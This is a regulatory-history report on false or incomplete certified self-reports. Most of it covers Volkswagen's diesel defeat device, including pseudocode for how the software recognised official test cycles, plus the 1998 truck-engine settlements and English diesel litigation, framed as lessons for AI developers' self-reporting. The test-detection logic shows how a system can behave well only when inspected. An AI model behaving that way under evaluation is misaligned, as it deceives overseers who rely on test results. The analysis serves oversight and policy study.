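# Failures of certified self-reporting at Volkswagen, Boeing and Enron, and what they predict for AI developers

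## Certified self-reports and why regulators rely on them

A certified self-report is information that a company produces about itself and formally vouches for to a regulator or the public. Examples include a carmaker's exhaust measurements, an aircraft maker's evidence that a new design meets safety rules, and a corporation's annual accounts. Governments depend on such reports in many industries. This study covers three US cases in which the reports were false or incomplete: Volkswagen's diesel cars, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and the accounts of Enron and other clients of the audit firm Arthur Andersen. Companies that build advanced AI models have begun to report on their own systems in a similar way, so these older failures can serve as evidence about how AI developers' reports might fail.

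### Why a regulator lets a company report on itself

Regulators rely on self-reports because the company already has the information. A company's engineers write its engine software and its accountants book its transactions, while an outside inspector starts with whatever the company hands over. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI, describing an "inherent information deficit between industry and government".

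Regulators also rely on companies because their employees understand the product. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, severely criticizes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handed work to Boeing. It still acknowledges that aviation authorities worldwide use manufacturers' employees to judge compliance for this reason, and that the FAA relied on them more as aircraft grew more complex.

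Regulators also rely on certified self-reports because doing without them would cost more. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, told senators that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do the delegated work itself, according to AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019). He also said that the European regulator relies on delegation "much more than we do", the trade publication AIN (2019) reported. Elwell was defending the practice two and a half weeks after the second 737 MAX crash, and his figure is for replacing the whole system at once. The FAA could have taken back a handful of safety-critical decisions for far less, so the figure is a decent argument for delegation in general but does little to justify delegating any particular decision.

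The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was similarly selective in checking car emissions. It tested a few dozen vehicles already on the road each year, according to the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress. Diesels made up about 3% of US car sales in 2014, and the EPA later cited their small numbers as one reason it had not monitored them more closely. This was a sensible use of a small budget, but it meant diesel makers had little to fear from an inspection.

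Another argument for certified self-reports is that they keep responsibility with the manufacturer. In his prepared testimony, *The State of Airline Safety* (2019), Elwell stressed that the manufacturer must ensure that its aircraft meets the regulations and run the tests that prove it. If the government did all the testing, a manufacturer whose product failed could defend itself by saying that the government had passed it.

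Regulators who rely on certified self-reports assume that a company has more to lose than to gain by lying. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, cites interviews with outside experts who saw no clear warning sign of the fraud, partly because people had assumed that reputational damage and stiff US penalties would be enough to deter a carmaker. Volkswagen's own record already gave reason to doubt this. The company had failed to disclose two devices that altered the emission controls on about 25,000 cars of model year 1973, and the Congressional Research Service lists the penalty as $120,000, or less than five dollars a car.

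### The three regimes on paper

To sell cars in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the EPA for each "test group" of vehicles with a common engine and emission control design. The manufacturer tests the cars on rollers in a laboratory, through five standard cycles that simulate city driving, highway driving, aggressive driving, cold weather, and hot weather with the air conditioning on. It submits the results and must disclose every auxiliary emission control device, meaning any part of the design that adjusts the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Some of these devices are legal, such as those that protect the engine from damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving but not in the official test, without a permitted reason, is an illegal defeat device. EPA staff review the application, choose some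 vehicles for confirmatory tests at the agency's laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, partly at random and partly by risk, and then grant or refuse the certificate. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that in the Volkswagen years the confirmatory tests used only the standard cycles, so the agency had the manufacturer's results, the manufacturer's list of devices and its own repeat of the same tests on a sample. After sale, the manufacturer again did most of the checking, on customers' cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles.

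For an aircraft, the equivalent document is the type certificate, or an amended type certificate for a change to an existing design. The manufacturer draws up the plans and carries out the inspections, laboratory tests and flight tests, and the FAA decides whether the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the standards. The FAA delegates some of the findings behind that decision. Delegation in some form goes back to the 1920s, according to another statement by Elwell, and Congress authorised the modern designee programme in 1958. The current version is the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA set up in 2005 and which lets a company's own employees perform certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA decides project by project which findings to delegate. Delegating familiar, low-risk items was meant to let government engineers concentrate on new or safety-critical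 ones. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX certificate in January 2012, the FAA ruled the next month that the Boeing ODA could manage the project, and the certificate followed in March 2017. The FAA judged Boeing's evidence directly on the items it had kept and relied on the word of Boeing employees acting as its representatives for the rest.

A company with publicly traded shares prepared its own financial statements and filed them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in an annual report, the Form 10-K. An outside accounting firm, which the company chose and paid, examined the books and gave an opinion on whether the statements fairly presented the company's finances under accepted accounting principles. SEC staff could query a filing but did not audit the books. The SEC and investors saw the accounts and the auditor's opinion, and took the underlying records largely on trust.

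Company officers signed these reports without expressly certifying them. From 1980 the SEC required the principal executive officer, the principal financial officer, the controller or chief accountant, and a majority of the board to sign the 10-K. A quarterly report did not need the chief executive's signature. In 1998 the SEC proposed that signatories also certify that they had read the document and knew of no false statement or misleading omission of an important fact. More commenters opposed the idea than supported it, with the opposition mainly on behalf of directors. The SEC still had no such rule when it proposed one again in June 2002, in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002).

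Before 2002, an officer who signed a false report could already face liability for fraud, and a federal appeals court had held in 2000 that a corporate officer who signs a filing "makes" the statements in it. But officers did not have to make a personal declaration about what they had read and knew. The SEC had justified its 1980 signature rule by saying it expected people who had to sign to pay more attention to the contents. In 2002 it gave much the same reason for adding a certification, which suggests that it no longer thought signatures were enough. Congress required certification that year in section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. As GAO, the audit agency of Congress, noted in *Securities and Exchange Commission*, the resulting rule made the principal executive and financial officers certify the financial and other information in annual and quarterly reports. It also made companies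 maintain and evaluate the internal procedures that produce that information.

### Who employs the checker, and who can overrule the checker

People often use "self-certification" loosely for all of these arrangements. Two questions separate them.

| Form | Who employs the checker? | Who can overrule the checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | The company | The company's managers; a regulator can reject the result afterwards |
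| Delegated certification | The company, although the checker acts for the agency | The agency |
| Third-party attestation | An outside firm that the company hires | The outside firm's own partners; the company can only change firms, and a regulator can reject the accounts |

The emissions regime combined self-certification, through the manufacturer's own tests, with a government decision based on those tests. The ODA is delegated certification, and the audit of annual accounts is third-party attestation.

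Elwell told the Senate that the FAA's designee programme "is not self-certification; the FAA retains strict oversight authority." He was right according to the last column of the table, but the middle column shows little difference from self-certification, since the person who makes the finding is still paid by the company that wants the certificate. The FAA's authority also depends on the company's employees, because it can overrule a finding only if it learns that something is wrong with it, and on a delegated item they are the people best placed to tell it. An outside auditor is more independent of the company's managers, but relies on them for records and can lose the client by displeasing them.

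### Four ways a certified report can be wrong

A rule might require every model of ladder to hold 150 kg, and require the maker to test each model and certify the result.

- A knowing falsehood: the ladder buckles at 120 kg and the maker certifies that it held 150.
- An omission: the ladder holds 150 kg, and the maker leaves out that two others of the same model cracked during the trials.
- A statement that meets the rule but misleads: the rule specifies a dry ladder, so the maker truthfully certifies a dry pass for a model it sells to window cleaners, knowing that the steps give way when wet.
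- An honest error: the maker's scale reads too high and nobody has noticed.

A knowing falsehood and an honest error can produce the same wrong number, so a retest will not reveal whether the maker knew the number was wrong. The EPA holds that an illegal defeat device is not always a sign of deliberate cheating, because engineers sometimes make poor design decisions or fail to understand how the engine and the emission controls interact. A regulator that finds a discrepancy therefore still has to find out why it exists, and it will ask the company's own employees first.

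No report can contain everything, so regulators also need a rule for what may be left out. Under securities law, a fact is material, and so belongs in the report, if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. A company must also add any further material information needed to keep its required statements from misleading. Much of what looks like clever compliance is therefore an unlawful omission. Similarly, the ban on defeat devices forbids carmakers to satisfy the test procedure while defeating its purpose. In both cases, regulators had foreseen that companies might follow only the letter of the rules and had prohibited it, but the prohibition did not guarantee that they could detect it.

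A product can also comply with the rules and be dangerous without anyone lying. After the 737 MAX crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the aircraft had been certified in line with FAA regulations. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was broken. The system may well have been broken, but that does not settle whether Boeing's reports to the FAA were complete. A dangerous aircraft can pass because the rules are weak, because the agency did not know enough to apply them properly, or for both reasons.

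### What happened in the three cases

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test and turned down the pollution controls the rest of the time. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx). Researchers at West Virginia University measured the excess in a study published in 2014, and the EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015. Volkswagen had sold more than half a million affected cars in the United States.

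Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without input from the pilots. Important facts about MCAS did not reach the FAA officials who needed them. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash.

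Enron, a Houston energy trading company, made its finances look far healthier than they were by using special purpose entities, separate legal vehicles that could hold assets and debts off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts, and Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. In June 2002 another Andersen client, the telecommunications company WorldCom, disclosed that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks.

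## How Volkswagen's defeat device passed the emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit on NOx in the EPA's laboratory test. The company submitted real measurements, which the EPA could reproduce. Its applications for certification were false because they did not disclose the software that made the cars pass, and because its employees certified that the cars met US emissions standards when they knew otherwise.

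### What US law counts as a defeat device

An auxiliary emission control device becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that a driver could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. The federal regulation allows four exceptions:

- The official test substantially includes the same conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
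- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The device applies only to emergency vehicles.

The first exception makes sense because any extra pollution in those conditions already shows up in the test result. The definition does not require intent or a way of recognising a test.

A manufacturer has to claim these exceptions openly. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2016), a research organisation, found that the US and EU exceptions were effectively identical but differed in how a manufacturer obtained one. In the United States, the manufacturer must state in its application which parameters each auxiliary device senses and justify the device. EPA engineers can therefore object to a device before any car goes on sale, provided the manufacturer has disclosed it.

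The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 86.1809–12 Prohibition of defeat devices* (2013) allowed the EPA to investigate a suspected defeat device by testing a car in any conditions that fit normal use. But the EPA's confirmatory tests used only the standard cycles, which the software was built to recognise.

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and accepted as true the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*. According to that statement, a Volkswagen representative signed a declaration with the applications for certificates. The declaration said that, to the best of the group's information and belief, the emission controls would not create an unreasonable risk to public health, and that Volkswagen had tested all vehicles in accordance with good engineering practice. The supervisors involved knew that the company would not have received the certificates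 if they had disclosed the software.

### How the software recognised the test

A car on the laboratory rollers follows a published chart of speed against time. The US urban cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. Publishing the cycle makes the test fair, since any laboratory can check another's result, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly how a car will be driven during the test.

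In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how Volkswagen exploited this. They studied the Bosch engine control unit, the computer that ran the engine in all the cars involved in the scandal. They collected its software from car-tuning enthusiasts and Volkswagen's website for repair shops, along with Bosch technical documents that tuners had traded online. They could not guarantee the documents were authentic, but checked that the key parts matched the code.

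The decision came down to one variable, which appears in the Bosch documents as the customer-specific "acoustic condition". A value of 1 put the car in test mode and a value of 0 put it in road mode. In simplified form, the rule was:

```
when the engine starts:
    if coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and air pressure are in range:
        mode = TEST
    else:
        mode = ROAD

while mode is TEST:
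    for each stored test cycle:
        if distance driven does not fit this cycle at this time:
            rule out this cycle
        if this cycle has a steering check, and the wheel stays
           more than 20 degrees off centre for over 1 second:
            rule out this cycle
    if no cycle remains, or the trip exceeds a set limit
       on time or engine revolutions:
        mode = ROAD
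```

The starting conditions excluded very little. In one version, the three temperatures could be anywhere between −50 and 140 °C, so almost any trip began in test mode. The software distinguished tests from ordinary driving mainly by comparing time and distance. For each stored test cycle, it held two curves giving the least and most distance a car on that cycle could have covered at each moment. FTP-75, for example, covers about 18 km in 31 minutes, so a car that had travelled 40 km in that time did not match it. Once a trip fell outside the curves for every stored cycle, the car switched to road mode.

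The software started in test mode and left it only after ruling out every known test cycle. This kept it from mistaking a test for an ordinary trip, which could expose the whole scheme. Mistaking an ordinary trip for a test only made the car run cleaner than Volkswagen wanted.

Volkswagen's comparison with test cycles first appears in software dated May 2007, which stored five profiles. Later versions stored seven and then ten. The last three profiles were much looser than the others, and one of them matched ten known test cycles. Volkswagen added these three together with the steering check, which works because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

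In the statement of facts, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers changed the 2.0-litre cars to start in road mode and switch to test mode when the software detected a test. Contag and colleagues instead described cars that started in test mode and switched to road mode. The two accounts may concern different versions of the software. Most of the software Contag and colleagues examined checked for European test cycles, and they had no Bosch document for the version with the steering check, so they reconstructed that part from the code.

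### What changed on the road

Diesel engines use several controls to reduce NOx, and each makes the car worse in some other way.

| Control | How it reduces NOx | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds some exhaust back into the engine's air intake | More soot, which clogs the particulate filter |
| NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, then purges it with 2 to 10 seconds of a richer fuel mixture | More fuel and more soot |
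| Urea injection | Adds a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, to the exhaust, where it helps to break down NOx | A larger tank or more frequent refills |

The acoustic condition determined which of two sets of values the software used to calculate how much air the engine should take in, and so how much exhaust it should recirculate. It also changed the correction the software added to the amount of fuel in the small early injections, which was fixed in test mode but varied with engine speed in road mode.

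In the larger 3.0-litre engine, developed by Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, the defeat device mainly reduced the urea dose. Audi's engineers programmed the car to inject less urea in normal driving than under test, so it removed less NOx on the road. The account of the NOx trap is less specific. Volkswagen admitted in general terms that road mode made the emission controls of the 2.0-litre cars substantially less effective. Contag and colleagues showed in detail how software could reduce purging of the trap, but only for a Fiat.

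The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 US cars with defeat devices, from model years 2009 to 2016. The roughly 500,000 with the 2.0-litre engine emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, while the 3.0-litre cars emitted up to nine times the limit. These are the highest readings, so multiplying them by the number of cars would greatly exaggerate the total pollution. The Congressional Research Service cited reports that Volkswagen had installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

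Contag and colleagues also wrote a program that searched engine software for the pairs of curves that indicate a defeat device and compared them with known test cycles. It successfully analysed 924 software files for Volkswagen group cars and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them (44%), of which 333 had at least one active test profile. In 247 files, they confirmed that the acoustic condition changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. The researchers used whatever files they could find, so 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen's diesels that had the device. The results do show that the device was a standard component that engineers maintained across many models for years.

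### Why Volkswagen wanted two modes

The United States adopted much stricter NOx limits in 1998, phased them in from 2004 and applied them fully to cars of model year 2007. Volkswagen was then planning to sell a new 2.0-litre diesel, the EA 189, in America, in a project called US'07. Its engineers could lower NOx by recirculating more exhaust, but this would produce more soot, which would wear out the particulate filter. New York's attorney general alleged in a complaint, cited by Contag and colleagues, that the filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use instead of the required 120,000.

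To use enough urea on the road, cars with the 3.0-litre engine would have needed a bigger tank, which would have taken space from the boot, or more frequent service visits. Audi thought either change would make the cars harder to sell.

Volkswagen's supervisors concluded in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also attracted enough American buyers. The problem was as much commercial as technical, since the cars did meet the limits in test mode, at least for as long as the parts lasted. Volkswagen could have fitted more durable or more expensive equipment, accepted a less attractive car, or stayed out of the market.

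The engineers took the idea from Audi, which already had software with two modes. On 17 May 2006 a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was pure cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used for US'07" in that form. A supervisor in the engine development department authorised its use in the project anyway. That autumn lower-ranking engineers, supported by their supervisors, objected and took the matter to the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in about November 2006 they explained to him what the software did. He decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

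The project had more technical problems in 2007, and members of the emissions team disagreed about how to proceed. After a heated meeting around 5 October, the next head of the department let the project continue, knowing that the cars could pass the US tests only with the defeat device.

James Liang, a diesel engineer at Volkswagen's headquarters in Wolfsburg, admitted in his plea agreement to using the defeat device software during development of the EA 189 and helping to make it work (*Text of the plea agreement entered into by Volkswagen engineer*, published by Equipo Nizkor, 2016). In March 2007 he attended meetings with the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) at which his colleagues explained the emission controls in detail but deliberately left out the planned defeat device. In 2008 he helped calibrate the device, and that May he moved to the United States to assist with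 the launch. Regulators would normally have reason to trust such a detailed briefing from people who understood the system thoroughly.

Volkswagen had another chance to stop in 2012, when parts began to fail in customers' 2.0-litre cars. Its engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. In July they explained the problem to the new head of the brand's engine development and to a supervisor in quality management, using a document that illustrated how the software worked. Both told the engineers to destroy the document.

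The engineers then proposed the steering check so that the software could more reliably distinguish tests from driving. This would address the failing parts by making the cars spend more time in the dirtier mode. Some employees again expressed concern, but in April 2013 the same head of engine development, by then responsible for engines company-wide, approved it. Volkswagen installed the change in new cars and later in older ones during maintenance, telling owners that the update improved their cars. Contag and colleagues found the steering check in four software files for the Passat, all apparently from December 2014, when CARB was already investigating the company's emissions.

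The two plea agreements leave some questions about responsibility open. The supervisors in Volkswagen's statement of facts are senior employees below the company's management board, so their decisions do not establish whether anyone on the board knew. The company and the Department of Justice also agreed on the statement's contents, and it expressly omits some facts known to them.

Bosch's role is also an open question. Volkswagen admitted that its own employees and those of a Berlin engineering firm that it half owned had designed and created the defeat device. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch created it and Volkswagen enabled it. As far as they could tell, Bosch wrote all the code in the control unit, and each carmaker then set the numerical values for its own models. Both accounts could be partly right if Volkswagen specified what the software should do and Bosch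 wrote it.

### Hard cases for the definition

Volkswagen's software is easy to identify as a defeat device because it compared each trip with the official test cycles. A less obvious case is General Motors' Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995, whose engines burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit, and the official test ran with the air conditioning off. Although the change had a real engineering purpose, General Motors still had to pay $11 million and recall the cars.

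The Fiat 500X, sold in Europe, used a timer. Contag and colleagues found two sets of instructions for purging its NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". After the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about the length of an official test, only the second set could start a purge, and purges became less frequent. The timing and the labels make an innocent explanation hard to believe. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test, a claim that could be defended literally because a timer measures only how long the engine has been running. The company had not acknowledged a defeat device when the researchers published their findings.

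An engineer can also tune an engine to run cleanly at the speeds and loads used in the test and pollute more at others, without any software that recognises a test. US regulators anticipated this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a manufacturer whose design was under investigation had to satisfy the EPA that the design did not "unnecessarily reduce" the effectiveness that the emission controls had shown in the test. Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer is sensible, but deciding whether a reduction is necessary still depends heavily on evidence from the people who designed the engine.

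Cold weather has caused the longest dispute. Many drivers often drive in the cold, so a device that weakens emissions controls at low temperatures may seem to meet the definition of a defeat device. The manufacturer can reply that the device is needed to protect the engine. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road, according to an article from the University of Michigan. About 90% exceeded the NOx limit that they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the limit. The manufacturers generally did not hide their devices but argued that the devices were exempt.

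These results do not prove that 90% of the models were illegal. In the English litigation over diesel emissions, both sides accepted that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limit outside the laboratory. They disagreed about which reasons for the difference in emissions were lawful.

On 10 July 2026, the English High Court ruled on what counts as a defeat device, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants. The trial examined sample cars from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. Volkswagen had settled earlier English litigation in 2022, as The Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in 'behemoth' diesel emissions litigation* noted. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emissions controls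 work better during the test than outside it. Showing only that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough.

The court upheld only two of the claimants' 38 allegations under this definition, according to Transport Topics' *Carmakers defeat most allegations in U.K. dieselgate case*. One concerned a coolant temperature device that an update had removed from Mercedes cars by December 2015, and the other concerned a fuel injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars. The two affected three of the 20 sample vehicles.

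The judge also considered what would follow if her definition was wrong. She took normal driving conditions to mean those that drivers commonly and regularly encounter, not any that might occur somewhere in the EU. She also held that a manufacturer relying on the engine-damage exception would have to prove an immediate risk that created a specific hazard while driving. A device that weakened the emissions controls only in extreme cold could therefore still be lawful, but gradual wear would not justify one that did so on an ordinary winter morning. On this wider approach, most of the allegations would still fail, but the court would find at least one defeat device in cars from each of the five manufacturers.

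The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the ban more broadly. Solicitors Journal's *High Court ruling leaves car owners uncertain* reported that the English judge had declined to follow several rulings by the EU court's Grand Chamber, so devices that are illegal in the EU could be legal in Great Britain. The EU court's approach seems better suited to a system of self-reporting. Outsiders can, with some difficulty, measure what a device does to emissions, but the best evidence of its purpose is usually in the manufacturer's own files. Volkswagen's purpose is unusually clear because the company admitted it and prosecutors obtained emails from the time.

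A defeat device's effect on emissions is difficult to measure. The High Court found that analysis on paper would usually be insufficient to prove that a device made emissions controls less effective, and that no method for isolating its effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory. This also limits the conclusions one can draw from studies like that of Contag and colleagues, who could show that software checked whether a car was being tested, but not how much extra pollution each car produced.

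The English definition may be overturned on appeal. The claimants' lawyers planned to argue that it was too narrow and conflicted with the EU rulings. *Lawyers aim to appeal Dieselgate ruling* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) reports that the High Court scheduled their application for permission to appeal for 7 and 8 October 2026. Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Citroën, were considering appeals against the findings against them, according to *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) by the law firm Clifford Chance.

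## The 1998 truck-engine settlements as a precedent

Volkswagen's supervisors approved their defeat device in 2006, eight years after the US government accused almost every maker of large diesel engines of something similar. On 22 October 1998, Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Navistar, Renault and Volvo agreed to settle charges that software in their truck engines weakened the emission controls during highway driving. Together they had 95% of the American market for such engines, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998).

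### What the government alleged

A diesel engine's computer controls the timing of fuel injection. Injecting fuel earlier saves fuel but produces more NOx. The government alleged that the computers used low-NOx timing during the official 20-minute test but injected fuel earlier in steady highway driving. It claimed that this raised highway NOx emissions between 1987 and 1998 to two or three times the limit of 4.0 grams per horsepower-hour of engine work. *United States of America v. Caterpillar, Inc*, a later ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises these allegations.

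The Department of Justice estimated that the companies had sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone. That was about 6% of all the NOx from US cars, trucks and industry that year, or as much as another 65 million cars would have produced.

Unlike Volkswagen's software, the truck engines' software responded to a real driving condition, highway cruising. That alone did not make it legal, but it gave the truck makers a better defence. They argued that the regulations had not clearly prohibited what they were doing and that the EPA had known about it for years. In Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'*, an official of the American Trucking Associations said the agency had known for seven to nine years. Margo Oge, who ran the EPA's Office of Mobile Sources, replied that the agency had found out only in 1997, when one company's engine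 failed a test and EPA staff examined it more rigorously than usual. She said none of the companies had ever told the EPA they were using these devices.

The government's formal complaints alleged less than Oge did. According to the notices in the Federal Register (1998), they said the companies had "not adequately disclosed" the software, so the companies may have disclosed something about it. No court decided who was right. Whatever the merits, the companies had a strong reason to settle, because they were building engines on temporary certificates and needed new ones to keep their assembly lines running. A vice president of Mack told Transport Topics that the EPA had "held a gun to our head". Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel settled without admitting liability, so the EPA's *Caterpillar, Inc. Diesel Engines Settlement* overstates the case when it presents as fact that the companies sold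 engines with illegal defeat devices.

### What the companies agreed to do

The civil penalties came to $83.4 million, then a record for an environmental case. The Congressional Research Service lists each company's penalty and number of engines, which is enough to calculate the penalty per engine.

| Company | Engines | Civil penalty | Penalty per engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar | 320,000 | $25 million | $78 |
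| Cummins | 400,000 | $25 million | $63 |
| Detroit Diesel | 430,000 | $12.5 million | $29 |
| Mack and Renault | 90,000 | $13 million | $144 |
| Navistar | 40,000 | $2.9 million | $73 |
| Volvo | 10,000 | $5 million | $500 |

The companies also agreed to spend $109.5 million on projects to reduce NOx. The EPA expected them to spend more than $850 million on cleaner new engines, cleaner rebuilds of old ones, pickup truck recalls, and testing.

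The consent decrees, which are settlements that a court can enforce, gave most of the companies until October 2002 to stop using the disputed software. In exchange, their engines had to meet the stricter 2004 emissions standard from that date, 15 months early. Caterpillar had told the government that removing the software at once would damage its engines so badly that nobody would buy them. Its decree therefore let its heaviest truck engines emit up to 7.0 grams of NOx in normal driving until the deadline, against the laboratory limit of 4.0 (EPA, 2013). This was a large concession, but refusing certificates to companies with 95% of the market would have stopped most American production of truck engines.

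The most important terms in the long run were the limits that applied outside the official test. Caterpillar's engines had to pass a second laboratory test, called Euro III, which measured emissions at steady speeds and loads. In normal driving, they also had to stay below a "not-to-exceed" limit, which from October 2002 was 1.25 times the laboratory limit. Software that raised emissions on the highway could now put an engine over a legal limit, though someone had to measure emissions on the road to detect the violation.

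Caterpillar also had to appoint a compliance auditor who had at least ten years' experience with diesel engines and no direct responsibility for developing the new ones. The auditor reported to the chief executive and sent the government a quarterly assessment that the company had not reviewed. The court later called the person in this role an "independent monitor", although the decree required Caterpillar's auditor to be a Caterpillar employee. The government could reject the company's choice, but the arrangement still relied on an employee to report candidly on the company.

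In 2002 Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to postpone the October deadline because meeting it would cost far more than anyone had expected. Cummins opposed them, saying it had invested heavily to meet the deadline and a delay would put it at a severe disadvantage. The court refused the request. A company that missed the deadline could still sell its engines if it paid a charge meant to match what its competitors had spent to comply.

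### Measuring trucks on the road

The EPA already had a portable instrument called ROVER when the investigation began. It consisted of a flow meter on the tailpipe, a gas analyser, a reader for the engine computer, and a notebook computer. It recorded emissions while the vehicle was moving, and staff could fit it to a car, a boat or a large truck without altering the vehicle. According to an archived EPA enforcement page, ROVER played a key role in the 1998 cases.

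ROVER reported grams of pollution per mile, but the limits for truck engines were in grams per unit of work. Checking an engine against its limit on the road therefore required an accurate measurement of how hard the engine was working as well as what came out of the exhaust. The decrees made the companies pay to solve this problem. Caterpillar had to spend $2 million on a programme with four phases, alone or jointly with the other manufacturers:

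- Study how accurately existing portable equipment could measure emissions and engine torque, the turning force from which one calculates work.
- Develop test procedures and choose city, suburban and highway routes, including one with at least 15 minutes at 65 mph or more.
- Test engines from model years 1988 to 1998 to establish how much they emitted in use.
- Test newer engines on the road until the money ran out.

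The decree capped spending on the first two phases at a combined 20% of the budget and on the third at another 20%, which left at least $1.2 million for checking newer engines. Caterpillar could not refuse to test on the grounds that the portable equipment was inadequate, but it kept its right to object if the government used the results against it in court.

West Virginia University did much of the technical work. According to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*, a team there pioneered portable emissions testing as part of the settlement. Its members included Carder, the engineer who later led the group that uncovered Volkswagen's excess emissions. The university's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) claims that its researchers built the world's first mobile on-board system for testing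 diesel emissions. That claim is doubtful because the EPA was using ROVER by 1997. The university's *Mobile Emissions Measurement System* makes a narrower, more plausible claim that its system was the only one able to measure a heavy diesel vehicle's gaseous emissions on the road per unit of work.

The EPA then extended the idea to the whole heavy-duty industry. *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From 2004 and Later Model Year* (Federal Register, 2000) introduced test procedures from model year 2007 that required engines to meet the standards across a broad range of operating conditions. Manufacturers also had to test engines in use and send the results to the agency. The EPA's *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data for Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* includes 2014 results from six companies, among them Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Navistar and Volvo. Manufacturers still reported their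 own results, but for engines in use as well as in the laboratory.

### Did Volkswagen know and go ahead?

After the Volkswagen scandal, the Congressional Research Service listed as an open issue why the EPA had missed Volkswagen's defeat device even though it had dealt with similar cases before. People who complain that the 1998 precedent was ignored may be blaming Volkswagen for knowing about it and installing the device anyway, regulators for applying its lesson only to trucks, or the government for settling for too little money.

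The evidence that Volkswagen knew is circumstantial. The settlements were public and included a record penalty, and any company selling diesel cars in America had reason to follow them. Two months before they were announced, the EPA sent the industry a bulletin, *Clean Air Act Prohibits "Defeat Devices" in Vehicles, Engines* (1998), which described recent cases against Honda and Ford and set out the law. The EPA also issued written guidance in October 1998. Caterpillar's decree cites this guidance where it requires the company to describe every auxiliary emission control device and justify any that made the controls less effective.

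Volkswagen had also faced emissions cases before. Besides the 1974 settlement over defeat devices in its 1973 models, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) lists a $1.1 million fine in 2005 for failing to notify the EPA promptly of a defective oxygen sensor in at least 329,000 cars and to correct it. The 2005 case involved withholding emissions information from the regulator, though not a defeat device, and came a year before Volkswagen approved the defeat-device software.

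The engineers and supervisors in Wolfsburg may not have been thinking about truck engines in 2006, but it hardly matters. Volkswagen's managers already knew they were doing something they had to hide, so they would have learned little from another precedent.

### Did regulators apply the lesson only to trucks?

This complaint has much better support. According to the EPA's page on ROVER, the device could test all types of vehicles, but the agency was using it mainly on large trucks. The 2000 rule on broader operating conditions covered heavy-duty engines, while the EPA's confirmatory tests for cars still used only the standard laboratory cycles. In March 2016 Carder and colleagues were still proposing on-road measurement for cars "similar to HDD [heavy-duty diesel] requirements". On 25 September 2015, a week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned carmakers that it might run additional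 tests for defeat devices.

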